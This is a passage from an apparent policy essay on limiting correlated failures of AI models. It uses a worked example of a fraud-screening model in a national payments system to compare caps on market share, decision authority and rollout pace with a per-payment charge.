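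One remedy, based on the chemical rules, is to add up everything that could fail together. Regulators would count all copies of one model towards a single limit, including copies sold under other names. They could count a modified version as a fraction, as they do with a second poison, but the right fraction would depend on how often the two versions make the same mistakes. The law can fix the numbers in advance for chlorine and ammonia, but someone would have to measure them for AI models by testing all the versions together.

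### Five limits on one payments system

Suppose people in one country make 100 million payments a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. One company's AI model screens 60 million of them for fraud and can block those it flags. A faulty update makes it block every payment it screens, and the company takes six hours to notice and restore the old version. By then the model has blocked 15 million payments.

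A cap on training would make matters worse. On an ordinary day, a weaker model might wrongly block two in every 1,000 honest payments instead of one, which would raise the total from 60,000 to 120,000, and the faulty update would still block 15 million.

If no model could screen more than 25% of payments, the fault would block at most 6.25 million. Recovery would also be easier. If a model that screens 60% of payments fails, the other models have to handle two and a half times their normal load, compared with only a third more than normal if the failed model screens 25%. However, banks would have to pay for at least four models and for the spare capacity.

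A limit on authority could forbid the model to block payments under $100. If nine payments in ten are that small, the fault would then block 1.5 million payments. The rule would also let more fraud through. If one small payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, averaging $40, and the model would have caught them all, the rule costs about $216,000 a day, or $79 million a year. Criminals would soon learn to steal in small amounts, so the cost would be higher.

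A limit on pace could allow a new version to screen only 1% of the model's payments on its first day. The fault would then block 150,000 payments, if the company noticed it as quickly. But the limit would also delay the response to new criminal tricks, because the old version would still be screening the other 99% of payments after the company had trained a better one. Amodei's waiting period would make no difference, because it restricts how companies build models, not how banks use them.

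The government could instead charge each company 0.01 cents per payment for each percentage point of its share. The company with 60% would pay 0.6 cents per payment, or $360,000 a day, and a company with 25% would pay $62,500. If being large saves the company with 60% a cent per payment, it will pay the charge and stay large. The faulty update would still block 15 million payments, but the government would have about $131 million a year to spend on backups.

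The caps on share, authority and pace multiply each other's effect. With all three in force, the fault would block about 6,250 payments instead of 15 million. But if the four models run in the same data centre and it loses power, none of them can screen payments, whatever their share or the age of their software. Only the cap on authority would help then, because payments under $100 could still go through if the payment network ran somewhere else.
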